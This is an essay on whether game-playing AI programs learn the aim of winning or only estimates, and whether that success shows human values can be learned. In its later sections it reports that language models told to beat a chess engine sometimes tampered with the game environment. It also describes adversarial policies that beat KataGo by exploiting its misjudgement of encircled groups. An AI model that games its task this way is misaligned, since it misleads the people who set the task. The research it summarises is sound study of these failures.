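0.60 · F(win in 11) + 0.35 · F(loss in 14) + 0.05 · F(draw)

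where *F* is the current reward for each outcome. People can replace *F* without making the network obsolete, so the design keeps the forecast and the objective in separate places.

The rewards are also partly learned, so we need to ask whether they are estimates or objectives too. Their order comes from people. If people ranked slow wins above quick ones and retrained the program, the rewards would change to match, and a reward in the wrong order would be a mistake. The sizes of the gaps between rewards depend instead on the program's recent results. Suppose that half the recent games were losses, 30% slow wins and 20% quick wins. If all losses count as equal and each result earns the share of games that ended worse, a loss earns 0, a slow win 0.5 and a quick win 0.8. A 70% chance of a quick win, with a 30% chance of losing, is then worth 0.56, so the program chooses it over a certain slow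 win. If the program later wins quickly in 40% of games and slowly in 10%, a quick win earns only 0.6 and the gamble is worth 0.42, so the program chooses the slow win.

Nobody decided how much risk a quick win is worth, and the ranking of outcomes doesn't specify it, so the program's answer can't be wrong by that standard. On this point the program has learned a small part of an objective. Under perfect play in a game without chance, each move would lead to a known outcome, so the order of outcomes would be enough and the gaps between them would not matter. Schmidt and colleagues also tried a version with a bonus for winning, to reflect the difference in kind between a win and a loss, but people have to choose the size of that bonus too.

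The ranking method was tested only on a very small game, in which two chess kings on a three-by-nine board each try to reach the far side or capture the other. At the end of training, programs that learned only from wins and losses still failed to hold out as long as possible in lost positions against a perfect opponent. Programs with a hand-tuned reward for speed reached perfect play quickly. The ranking method learned slowly at first, because it had no earlier games to compare with, but it also came to play well.

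### MuZero's predicted reward

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, can look like a program that learned the aim of the game by itself, because it searches without using the rules and one of its outputs is called a reward. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

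AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game, while MuZero's uses a learned model. One part of the model turns the current position, or the latest images on an Atari screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts good actions and the value from a hidden state. The program can therefore look several moves ahead without running the real game.

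Training compares these predictions with what actually happened. Without the term that discourages large weights, the loss is

l = Σₖ [lʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(**π**ₖ, **p**ₖ)]

where *k* runs from 0 to 5 steps ahead. For each step, *u* is the reward that the game gave and *r* is the predicted reward, *z* is the target for the value *v*, and **π** and **p** have the same meaning as in AlphaZero's loss. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), a later analysis, also gives the target for *r* as the real reward that the program received. If the model predicts 100 points for an action that earned 10, the prediction is wrong and training lowers it. If somebody changed the points in the game and retrained the program, the predictions would change accordingly. MuZero's learned reward is an estimate.

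For chess and other board games, which have no rewards before the end, Schrittwieser and colleagues left the reward term out of MuZero's loss. The network instead learns to predict the final result, *z*, as in AlphaZero. The search does not treat checkmate specially and can continue past the end of the game, where the network has to learn to keep giving the same value. But the rules of chess still determined when MuZero's actual training games ended and who had won.

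The researchers had to increase the network's input for chess from the last eight positions, which AlphaZero used, to the last 100 so that MuZero could predict draws correctly. A chess position can look playable when the game is about to end under the fifty-move rule, which depends on the previous hundred half-moves. The correct result does not depend on what the network predicts, so without that history the network would have misjudged such positions.

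### Evolved rewards and the two roles of reward

In Quake III's *Capture the Flag*, two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player makes thousands of decisions in a game, and one win or loss at the end gives very little information about which were good. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* by giving each agent an internal reward for events during the game, such as capturing a flag, and letting the size of those rewards evolve.

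Training happened at two levels. At the inner level, each of 30 agents learned by reinforcement to collect as much of its own internal reward as possible. At the outer level, the system compared the agents by how likely their teams were to win, and replaced weaker agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. In symbols, if ρₜ stands for the game points at time *t* and **w** turns them into internal reward, the two levels maximise

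J_inner = E[Σₜ γᵗ **w**(ρₜ)]

J_outer = P(the agent's team wins)

Agents that received a reward only for winning learned nothing. Agents with hand-tuned rewards improved but levelled off below strong human players, while agents with evolved rewards far surpassed those players. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents with evolved rewards. Two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of these agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of their games. The evolved rewards were only part of the reason, since the full system also had a new network design and a memory.

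Whether these agents learned an objective depends on which level is run again. If we redefined winning as tagging the most opponents and repeated only the inner level with the old internal rewards, the agents would keep learning to capture flags. If we repeated both levels, agents that tagged opponents would win more often and their internal rewards would spread. Whether an agent is making an error also depends on the level. An agent that earns a lot of internal reward by picking up flags but loses its matches is succeeding at the inner level, but the outer level is likely to replace it.

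Over the whole training process, both answers are yes. The internal reward is something like a guess about what an agent should practise, judged by whether the agent wins matches. It is not a forecast in the way that AlphaZero's *v* is, because the reward for picking up a flag cannot be compared with a match result. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the internal reward as a proxy for winning. The programmers supplied the aim of winning and the list of events that could earn a reward, and the system learned how much each event should count.

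Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto had earlier described this arrangement in general terms. In their account, a designer has a measure of success, called fitness by analogy with evolution, and looks for the reward function that will lead a particular learning agent to score highest on it. The best reward may differ from the measure itself because the agent has limited time and foresight. Suppose the designer cares only about how much an agent eats, and the agent has to drink before it can eat. An agent rewarded only for eating may take a long time to discover this, so an extra reward for drinking can lead it to eat more over its lifetime. If the designer cared about something else, the same search would produce a different reward. When eating is the goal, a reward that leads to little eating is a bad one, however much of it the agent collects. On both questions, then, a reward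 found this way counts as an estimate of what will help.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) draw the underlying distinction in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, crediting earlier work by Sorg. A reward can define the task an agent is supposed to learn, and it can also provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. The result of a chess game defines the task, while a reward for drinking or for picking up a flag helps the agent learn.

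Learned rewards in games have mostly served as guidance, because the rules already define winning and a program usually lacks information along the way. Researchers also need a way to compare learned rewards, and in a game the obvious way is to count wins, so a method that learned a different definition of winning would look broken. Guidance can also take forms other than a reward. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point on the board at the end of the game, which helps it find the area it misjudged. Wu found that these extra predictions made learning noticeably more efficient.

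Guidance can accidentally change the task, as with the chess program that learns to collect pieces and lose. One well-known precaution, due to Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, is to reward only *changes* in some measure of progress Φ. In a game without discounting, moving from position s to position s′ earns an extra Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole game, all the intermediate terms cancel and the extra reward adds up to

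Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Suppose Φ is the lead in material, except that it is zero for every finished game. It is also zero at the start, when the sides are equal, so the extra rewards sum to zero over a game. A program that captures a rook receives 5 points at once. If it then loses the game while still a rook ahead, the last step takes back the 5 points and adds the −1 for losing. The total is −1, as it would have been without the extra rewards. The internal rewards in the Quake experiment had no such safeguard, so selection by wins had to remove agents whose rewards had led them away from winning.

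Even a hand-written reward may fail to capture what people want. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one of their examples, an agent has two states and two actions in each, so it can behave in four ways. The designer considers three of them equally acceptable and wants to rule out only the one that uses the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable ways equally good makes the fourth just as good, so the designer can rank the fourth last only if the other three are not all equally good. The answer to the error question can therefore be yes for a hand-written reward, because the reward can be checked against what the designer wanted. Chess seldom raises this problem, because three numbers, for a win, a draw and a loss, express nearly everything that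 players want from a game.

### Learning from players without the results

*Deep learning for... chess* (2014), a blog post by the programmer Erik Bernhardsson, describes his chess program Deep Pink. He trained its evaluation function on 100 million games from an internet chess server without using the games' results. Most of the players were amateurs, and he reasoned that a grandmaster who took over partway through a game could probably turn it around, so the final result was weak evidence of how good any one position was.

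He used the players' moves instead. For each position *p*, he took the position *q* that the player had moved to and a position *r* that a random legal move would have led to. The function *f* scores a position for the side to move, which in both *q* and *r* is the opponent. If players generally choose good moves, *r* should be better for the opponent than *q*, so training pushed the network towards f(r) > f(q). It also pushed towards f(p) = −f(q), because a good move should keep a position as good as it was, and what is good for one player is bad for the other. Bernhardsson gave the network no information about how the pieces move.

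He then combined the learned function with a conventional search. Deep Pink beat him every time, though he calls himself a horrible player. It won about a third of its games against Sunfish, a simple chess program written in Python.

Deep Pink's evaluation depends on the definition of winning only through the moves of people who were trying to win. If the definition changes and Deep Pink trains again on the same 100 million games, its evaluation stays the same, because the training never used the results. Taken literally, the answer to the retraining question is therefore no. But if the players had known they were playing give-away chess, they would have tried to lose their pieces, and the same training method would have produced an evaluation suited to that game.

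Bernhardsson defined the function he wanted to approximate as the result of a game with perfect play, and he tested his approximation by having it play games. Deep Pink made plenty of mistakes by that standard, so it had learned a rough estimate. It had not learned that the aim of chess is to win. Bernhardsson supplied that aim when he decided that the players' moves were good and built a search that chose moves by the learned function's scores.

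His assumption about the players soon attracted criticism. In a follow-up post, *Deep learning for… chess (addendum)* (2014), he conceded that most amateur moves are probably not close to the best, but thought this did not matter much because the model learns to choose what most players would choose. This works when players make different mistakes. If 40% of them find the best move and the other 60% are spread evenly over five bad ones, each bad move is chosen by only 12%, so the best move is still the most common. If the 60% all make the same mistake, the model learns that mistake. Game results could reveal the error, but Deep Pink never trained on them.

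Programs that learn only to imitate human moves are harder still to classify. The follow-up post mentions one from 2008, a small network that Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained to predict an expert Go player's next move. The network gives each possible move a probability, and we can check these probabilities against the move the expert played. They are therefore estimates, but they estimate human behaviour, so predicting a brilliant move that the expert overlooked counts as an error.

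The two questions have no clean answer about winning here, because none of the network's outputs is meant to measure it. The network may give a move a high probability because the move is strong, because it is a common mistake, or because the players who chose it wanted something other than a win. If some experts in the records needed to win and others were happy with a draw, the network would learn to reproduce both kinds of move in about the proportions in which they occurred, and its probabilities alone would not show which players wanted which result. Rewards learned from human judgments are a separate case, because one program learns a score and another system is trained to maximise it.

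## Whether a trained program aims at winning or at its own evaluation

While AlphaZero was training, the results of its games kept correcting its evaluation. It played its matches against Stockfish with fixed weights, so those games did not correct any mistakes that remained. Such a program plays the move that its search and its network rate highest. Most people would say that it is trying to win. One could also say that it is trying to reach positions with a high evaluation, which are usually winning positions because of how it was trained.

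### Success metrics and target states

"Goal" can mean two things here. A *success metric* is a quantity that measures how well things went, such as the +1, 0 or −1 for a finished game. A *target state* is a situation the program's actions work towards, such as checkmate, an open file or a queen in the centre. Terminal and instrumental goals are both target states.

Training uses the success metric to shape the program, which then pursues whatever target states it has learned. These can be wrong even when the metric is right. NeuroChess was trained on the correct scores for wins, draws and losses, but it still brought its queen out in the first three moves.

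People who say that the aim of chess stayed fixed while networks learned to evaluate may mean that programmers set the scores for finished games and that play never changed them, which is true of AlphaZero. They may also mean that the trained program works towards winning when it plays. That is a claim about behaviour, so we can't settle it by reading the scoring code.

### The dispute over AlphaZero

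AI safety researchers have argued about whether a trained program aims at winning or at its own evaluation, and AlphaZero became their test case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, called this nonsense in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He argues that in the most useful modern methods, reward only controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network.

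REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods of this kind, shows what he means. After the program takes action *a* in state *s*, training changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, *R* is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. A reward of 1 makes the action more likely next time, a reward of 0 changes nothing, and a reward of −1 makes it less likely. The network never receives *R* as an input and never has to predict it. (In PPO, a newer method, the multiplier is the reward compared with what the program expected, as a footnote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* acknowledges.)

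A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objected that people design these algorithms to maximise reward, even if nobody can prove that a deep network will end up doing so. This objection and Turner's claim can both be right, because the objection is about the success metric and his claim is about target states.

Turner's earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, suggests a way to tell whether an agent is after reward itself. An agent rewarded for eating pizza is a reward optimiser if it would rather get the reward without eating than eat without getting the reward. This test can't be applied to AlphaZero's chess games, because AlphaZero cannot get the +1 reward without winning, or win without getting it.

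In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods like REINFORCE and PPO, which excludes AlphaZero because it plans by searching with its evaluation *v*. In the comments on the 2024 post, one reader mocked the argument for treating programs that plan as annoying exceptions. Turner replied that the argument also applies to AlphaZero. He said that training an evaluator on a signal and then searching with it does not make the whole system optimise that signal. The system might instead optimise something that correlated with the signal in training, such as capturing pieces. Turner would concede the point if most of the program's optimising came from a search on the reward itself.

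The commenter replied that tree search corrects the evaluator. If the network rates a losing capture highly, a deeper search will find the loss and reject the capture. If the search goes deep enough, it covers the whole game tree, every line ends in a real result, and errors in *v* no longer matter. On this view, the network is only a cache, a store of approximate answers that saves search time.

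A position between the two is that a program of this type plans by consulting its learned evaluation, and so works towards whatever that evaluation rates highly. Skade, in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, describes the design in general terms. Training teaches one part of the system, the critic, to predict reward, and the system searches for plans that the critic scores highly. Such a system will collect plenty of reward in situations like those it trained on, but elsewhere its behaviour depends on exactly what the critic learned.

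AlphaZero's search scores a new position with *v* unless the game is over there, in which case it uses the real result. Nearly every score in the opening comes from *v*, and the share that are real results grows as the game nears its end. Everyone in this dispute can accept that account, so some of the disagreement is about how to use the word "optimise". The rest is about how far the search can correct errors in *v*.

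The commenter also pointed out that these programs give up pieces or territory when ahead to make victory more certain, and take big risks when behind. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) notes the same indifference to points in AlphaZero. This is good evidence that AlphaZero does not pursue territory for its own sake. It doesn't show whether AlphaZero aims at winning or at its learned evaluation, because *v* doesn't depend on the margin of victory either, and a program that aimed only at a high *v* would give up the same points.

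Turner's condition, about where the optimising comes from, is harder to apply than it sounds. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed, with and without its search. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, which played its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the version that had beaten the European champion two years earlier. Elo converts differences in rating into expected scores, and a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone could expect to score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. But the search that produced this gap was mostly a search through the network's own estimates, so the gap doesn't show that the program was optimising the result directly.

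### How far search can correct the evaluation

The convergence argument is mathematically sound, but it gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. Searching every line four half-moves deep would take about 14 seconds, given Shannon's figure of 30 legal moves per position and AlphaZero's speed of 60,000 positions per second. Five half-moves would take nearly seven minutes. Six would take more than three hours, which is longer than AlphaZero had for a whole game.

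AlphaZero sees much further than this along some lines because it neglects others. In slightly simplified form, its search tries the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

*Q(a)* is the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the lines tried so far that begin with *a*, and is 0 for an untried move. *P(a)* is the probability the network gives the move. *N* counts the simulations that have passed through the position, and *n(a)* counts those that went on to try *a*. As *N* grows, the second term rises for moves that have rarely been tried, so the search eventually tries every move with a probability above zero. This is why the search converges, but the network's probabilities determine how long that takes.

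Suppose that ordinary moves in a position average 0.7, and that the network gives a winning sacrifice a probability of 0.001. The search first tries the sacrifice when 0.001√N exceeds 0.7, after 490,000 simulations, or about eight seconds. The wait is much longer if the sacrifice scores only 0.2 until the search finds the right follow-up, and the network gives the follow-up a probability of 0.001 as well. If the opponent's reply is forced, the search will try the follow-up once 40,000 simulations have reached that point. But while the sacrifice scores 0.2, it gets only about 0.002√N simulations, so N has to reach 4 × 10^14. At 60,000 simulations a second, this takes more than 200 years. AlphaZero's actual rule gives the second term more weight as the search continues, which cuts the wait to about a month.

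Endgames show the same limit in positions where the right answer is known. Victor Zakharov and Vladimir Makhnichev used a supercomputer at Moscow State University to tabulate perfect play with seven or fewer pieces. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post from the month DeepMind announced AlphaZero's chess results, proposed testing the program on such positions. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and according to the post, no chess program of the time would find many of these moves without the tables. A search would have to follow such a line for a thousand half-moves before the result could correct the evaluation. The tables ignore the fifty-move rule, so a real game might end in a draw long before then.

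Changing the rules after training would distinguish the two possible aims. Suppose AlphaZero learned chess with stalemate as a draw, and then only the code that scores finished games was changed, so that stalemating the opponent counts as a win. If a stalemate is one move away, the search reaches it, finds a score of +1 and plays for it. If it is 30 moves away, the search doesn't reach it, and the network still rates the positions that lead there as drawn, so the program doesn't play for them. The program would therefore work towards the new definition of winning near the end of the game, and towards the old one, stored in its evaluation, before that.

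### Contradictions between AlphaZero's outputs

So far "its own evaluation" has meant a single thing, but AlphaZero's network has two outputs, the move probabilities **p** and the evaluation *v*. If both reflected one consistent aim, the most probable move should usually lead to the position with the best evaluation. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports a systematic study of AlphaZero in which the two outputs contradicted each other in many states. For instance, the network might give a rook move the highest probability but rate the position after a bishop move higher.

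AlphaZero's loss function allows this because it never compares **p** and *v*. The study also found that *v* was inconsistent with itself and generalised poorly even when the program's moves were optimal. It attributes both problems to how the program explores. A program that plays well avoids bad positions, so it gets little practice at judging them.

A modified training method called VISA-VIS reduced the contradictions by up to 76%, the generalisation error of *v* by up to 50%, and the average error of *v* by up to 55%. Some contradictions remained even in the best case. The contradictions do not make AlphaZero a weak player, since the search combines **p** and *v* before each move, but they make it hard to say what the network on its own is aiming at.

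### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A program can play better than any human and still have large errors in its evaluation, if its usual opponents never lead it to the positions where the errors matter. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such positions by training a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

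The attacking program is bad at Go, and ordinary amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's network treats the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, so the method doesn't depend on a computer's precision.

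The researchers also gave KataGo more time, which tests the convergence argument directly. More search helped, but the attacker still won roughly 70% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions for every move. In these games KataGo kept playing towards positions that its network rated as won but were in fact lost. Its success metric was sound, since the rules of Go gave the correct result every time.

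Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first used a version of KataGo whose developers had added positions of this kind to its training. The second repeatedly trained the program against new attackers, and the third replaced the network with one of a different type. Some of the defences worked against the original attack, but when the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, the attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games, respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the captured ring.

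These programs have a weakness that only a specially trained opponent, or a person who has studied one, can exploit. Against everyone else, KataGo's evaluation agrees with the eventual result often enough that "it is trying to win" predicts its moves very well. That description fails when someone finds positions where the evaluation and the result differ, and three serious attempts to remove those positions did not succeed.

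### When a program pursues the wrong target competently

KataGo's failures are errors of judgement about who is ahead. In other experiments, agents judged their surroundings well but went to the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles. The agents were rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but often ran past the coin to the far end.

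The success metric in CoinRun was always right, since only the coin earned a reward. But an agent that headed for the end of the level earned the same reward as one that headed for the coin, so training did not favor either. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected further cases in *Goal Misgeneralisation*. In one, an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points.

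Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always near the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how far away each was, so neither goal describes the network well. The researchers found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the position of the cheese, and by altering the activity in these channels they could partly redirect the agent to a place they chose.

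All of these agents were small, and those in CoinRun and the maze acted without looking ahead. AlphaZero is better protected. Its search can reach the actual ends of games, and self-play gives it far more variety than the CoinRun training levels, whose coin was always in the same place. But this protection depends on the search and the varied training games, since correct rewards were not enough on their own, either for wins and losses in NeuroChess or for the coin in CoinRun.

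### A win stated in words

In every case so far, a simulator decided what counted as winning, and the program could only make moves in the game. Language models instead receive their aims as instructions in ordinary text. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told several models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them a computer environment in which they could do more than choose moves.

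Some of the models tampered with the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to do so in about 37% of its games and won that way in about 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in more than a tenth of its games and never succeeded. Both are "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not, tampered only after the researchers had told them that normal play would not succeed. Newer models have replaced all four, so the rates are of historical interest, but the experiment shows that a model given its aim in a sentence can pursue that aim by tampering with the game.

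Turner's pizza question applies here. For AlphaZero, winning the game and receiving a recorded win are the same event, because the simulator accepts only legal moves and applies the rules itself. In the language-model experiment, a model could get a win recorded without winning by the rules, and o1-preview sometimes did. It is unclear whether such a model misunderstood the instruction or understood it and ignored what the researchers meant. The researchers asked for a win and left the model to work out which methods were acceptable, much as people who ask a friend to beat a chess program rarely mention that tampering doesn't count.

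AlphaZero had no action that could change the score, so training never had to teach it to leave the score alone. The fact that it never tampered with the score is therefore little evidence of what it learned. The aim of chess stayed fixed during training because the program could not change the code that applied the rules. Whether the trained program aims at winning has to be tested separately, in play, and KataGo's record shows that even a superhuman program can fail that test.

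## The argument from game-playing success to learning human values

When people draw a lesson about human values from chess, they usually have in mind the evaluations, which networks learned, and not the aim of the game, which programmers supplied. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People wrote evaluation functions for chess and Go by hand for decades, and then learned evaluations beat them.
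2. An evaluation function is a kind of value, since it scores how good a position is.
3. Human values are like a good evaluation function in being complex and hard to write down.
4. So human values are better learned from data than written down.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Several writers have defended one of its steps or reached a similar conclusion in another way, but no well-known author seems to have made the whole inference from games to human values.

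In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, defends a general form of the first step. He argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a method that relies on more computation, through search or learning, eventually overtakes theirs. His first examples are chess and Go. He concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering such complexity. The contents he lists are ways of thinking about space, objects, other agents and symmetries. He doesn't mention ethics, but a reader who counts values among the contents of minds is close to concluding that programs should learn values too.

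Two AI safety researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, reach a similar conclusion without drawing on games. They suggest collecting people's judgments about specific cases, because people may have correct intuitions about values and still be unable to state the rules behind them. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), uses a comparison with pictures of faces to argue that a network trained on examples would make milder mistakes about human values than a person who tried to list those values.

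Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) uses chess to argue against the idea that a network could learn what "good" means from labelled examples. He mockingly suggests making a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing games, and writes that people had hoped for something that simple in the 1950s and it had not worked. AlphaZero's training is fairly close to what he described, and readers have since cited the success of neural chess programs against his essay. Their objection implies that if a network could learn "winning", perhaps it can learn "good" as well. This is about as close as anyone comes to making the full argument.

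### Deep Blue and the record of hand-written knowledge

Networks now evaluate chess positions better than any hand-written formula, so the argument's first step is true of chess today. It is less clear how general a lesson we can draw from the history. Sutton's leading example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he attributes its victory to massive search.

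Michael Nielsen, a self-described interested outsider to the field, notes in his comments on Sutton's essay that Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. It searched about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but it evaluated them with roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert advice. One feature gave a rook behind its own pawn about half the credit for an open file if the pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers said this was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Other features came from experts' analysis of games that earlier versions of the machine had lost. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which seems right. Sutton says that learning played no big role in it, so it is evidence for search but provides little evidence about learned evaluation.

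Nielsen also objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are ultimately the most effective, since it could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. Thrun's results with NeuroChess, published two years earlier, suggest he is right. Plenty of computing also doesn't depend on learning. Programmers still write operating systems and the software for pocket calculators by hand, and progress in factoring large whole numbers has owed more to mathematical insight than to faster machines. Nielsen quotes a DeepMind researcher, Danilo Rezende, who thinks the bitter lesson applies mostly where knowledge of a subject is weak or hard to express mathematically.

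Rezende's condition separates a chess program's evaluation of positions from its objective. It is hard to express what makes a position promising, and learned networks clearly outperformed hand-written evaluation at judging this. The definition of a win is easy to express, and AlphaZero's programmers wrote it by hand. A learned definition of winning could not beat the written one, because a match between them would need a definition of winning to decide it. The history of chess programs therefore shows the advantage of learned evaluation, but it includes no test of learned objectives against hand-written ones.

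### Two meanings of "value"

The second step is true if "value" has its reinforcement learning meaning, a forecast of future reward, but the conclusion is about human values in the ordinary sense.

An example from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, shows the difference between predicting an outcome and valuing it. A toll road would take five minutes off a journey. One driver will pay five dollars for that but not ten, while another always takes the fastest road, whatever it costs. A navigation program can learn from past trips how much time the toll road saves, and if it predicts five minutes and drivers save only one, their arrival times will reveal the error. Both drivers can rely on the same forecast, but when the toll is ten dollars they take different roads, because only one of them thinks five minutes is worth the money. Even a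 million recorded journey times would not show how much each driver would pay to save five minutes. Kaj Sotala, the researcher whose views the Institute reports, remarks that a system choosing the road for people has to determine whether they value time or money more.

Time and money are mostly means to other things, so the example doesn't reach anyone's final aims. But it is enough to show that the argument's premises and its conclusion are about different things.

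| Meaning of "value" | Is an evaluation function a value? | Conclusion that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of how well things will go by a given standard | Yes | Forecasts of what serves people's aims are better learned than written down |
| What people care about for its own sake | No, since it takes the worth of a win as given | Human values are better learned than written down |

If "value" means a forecast throughout, the argument is reasonable and its conclusion is useful. For example, with good patient records, it is better to learn a formula that predicts who will respond to a drug than to write one by hand. If "value" means an end in itself throughout, the conclusion is the one people want, but the premise is false. The argument seems to work only if the word changes meaning, from a forecast in the second step to an end in itself in the last.

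### Complicated for different reasons

A defender of the argument might drop the word "value" and argue by analogy instead. On this version, chess evaluation and human values are both too complicated to write down, and since learning worked for chess evaluation, it could also work for human values.

Chess evaluation and human values are complicated in different ways. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and in principle determine the value of every position, so a good evaluation is hard to write only because the calculation is too long. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for human values. People cannot write them down partly because the consequences of actions are hard to work out, as in chess, and partly because they are unsure or disagree about what they want.

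Irving and Askell describe two difficulties in learning human values. Values are hard to separate from facts, so even a hand-written rule may need a learned component. A rule that mentions gender, for instance, requires a program that can recognise it, and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers misclassified 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. More and better data can reduce that error. Irving and Askell add that values vary across cultures, legal systems and situations, and conclude that no learned model of them will apply everywhere. More data would describe this variation in greater detail but would not remove it.

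Some philosophers hold that happiness is the only thing good in itself. If they are right, human values are like chess in having a short objective with complicated consequences. But then the comparison supports writing the objective down, as the programmers did for chess, and learning only what leads to happiness.

### Learning what a face looks like

Grace's analogy to faces is stronger on this point, because nobody has a short text that determines what a human face looks like, and networks learned it anyway. She is answering Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. He argues that if a description of what people want omits one thing, such as their dislike of boredom, the future that fits it best might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks human, yet networks trained on photographs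 almost never leave out the nose. Children do leave it out when they draw from memory, and she thinks someone who forgets boredom when listing human values is making a similar mistake.

In her view, a trained network is more likely to get everything slightly wrong than to leave something out entirely. She asks how far its values would be from ours and how far is too far. The distance need not be zero, because people's values also differ from each other. More training data should reduce it. She allows that it could be very large if training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals.

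The analogy is imperfect because people are much better at judging faces than at recognising a good policy or a good future. Anyone who looks at a face will notice a missing nose, but a learned model of human values might omit something that the people checking it had also overlooked.

The other weak point is how people use the model. A face generator produces typical faces, while a planning program looks for the plan with the highest score, which is a harsher test of the model. Suppose a learned score is accurate for 999 plans out of 1,000, and the remaining plan is disastrous but has the highest score. A program that picks plans at random will choose the disaster once in a thousand times, while one that searches for the best score will choose it every time. KataGo lost to its specially trained opponent in this way. Defenders of Grace's analogy answer that people could build a planner that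 works like a face generator and produces typical good plans. That would remove much of the danger, but it would also keep the planner close to what people have already tried.

### What would settle a disagreement

Suppose two programmers disagree about which of two evaluation functions is better. They put each into the same search program and play 1,000 games from a variety of openings. The first function wins 300, draws 500 and loses 200, scoring 55%. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 matches. The programmers may still disagree about king safety or the winner's style, but they now know which function wins more games against the other in that program. DeepMind's match against Stockfish was persuasive for the same reason.

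Two learned models of what is good could disagree about how to answer a man with dementia in a care home who asks when his wife, who died years ago, is coming. One model might give a higher score to gently telling him that she died, and the other to a comforting evasion. How could anyone find out which model is right?

A survey is the obvious counterpart of the match. Suppose 550 out of 1,000 people prefer the evasion. The sampling error is under two percentage points, so the survey is nearly as precise as the match was. It shows that the second model agrees better with the people surveyed. Supporters of the first model can answer that most of those people have never looked after anyone with dementia, or that the man himself always hated being lied to. These objections may be wrong, but the survey does not refute them, whereas supporters of a checkmated player could not dispute the loss in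 this way.

In a trial, some homes could follow the first model and others the second, while researchers recorded how distressed the residents were and how much they trusted the staff. But if the evasive homes had less distress and also less trust, somebody would have to decide how much each matters. The two models already differ on that, so each might come out ahead by its own scoring.

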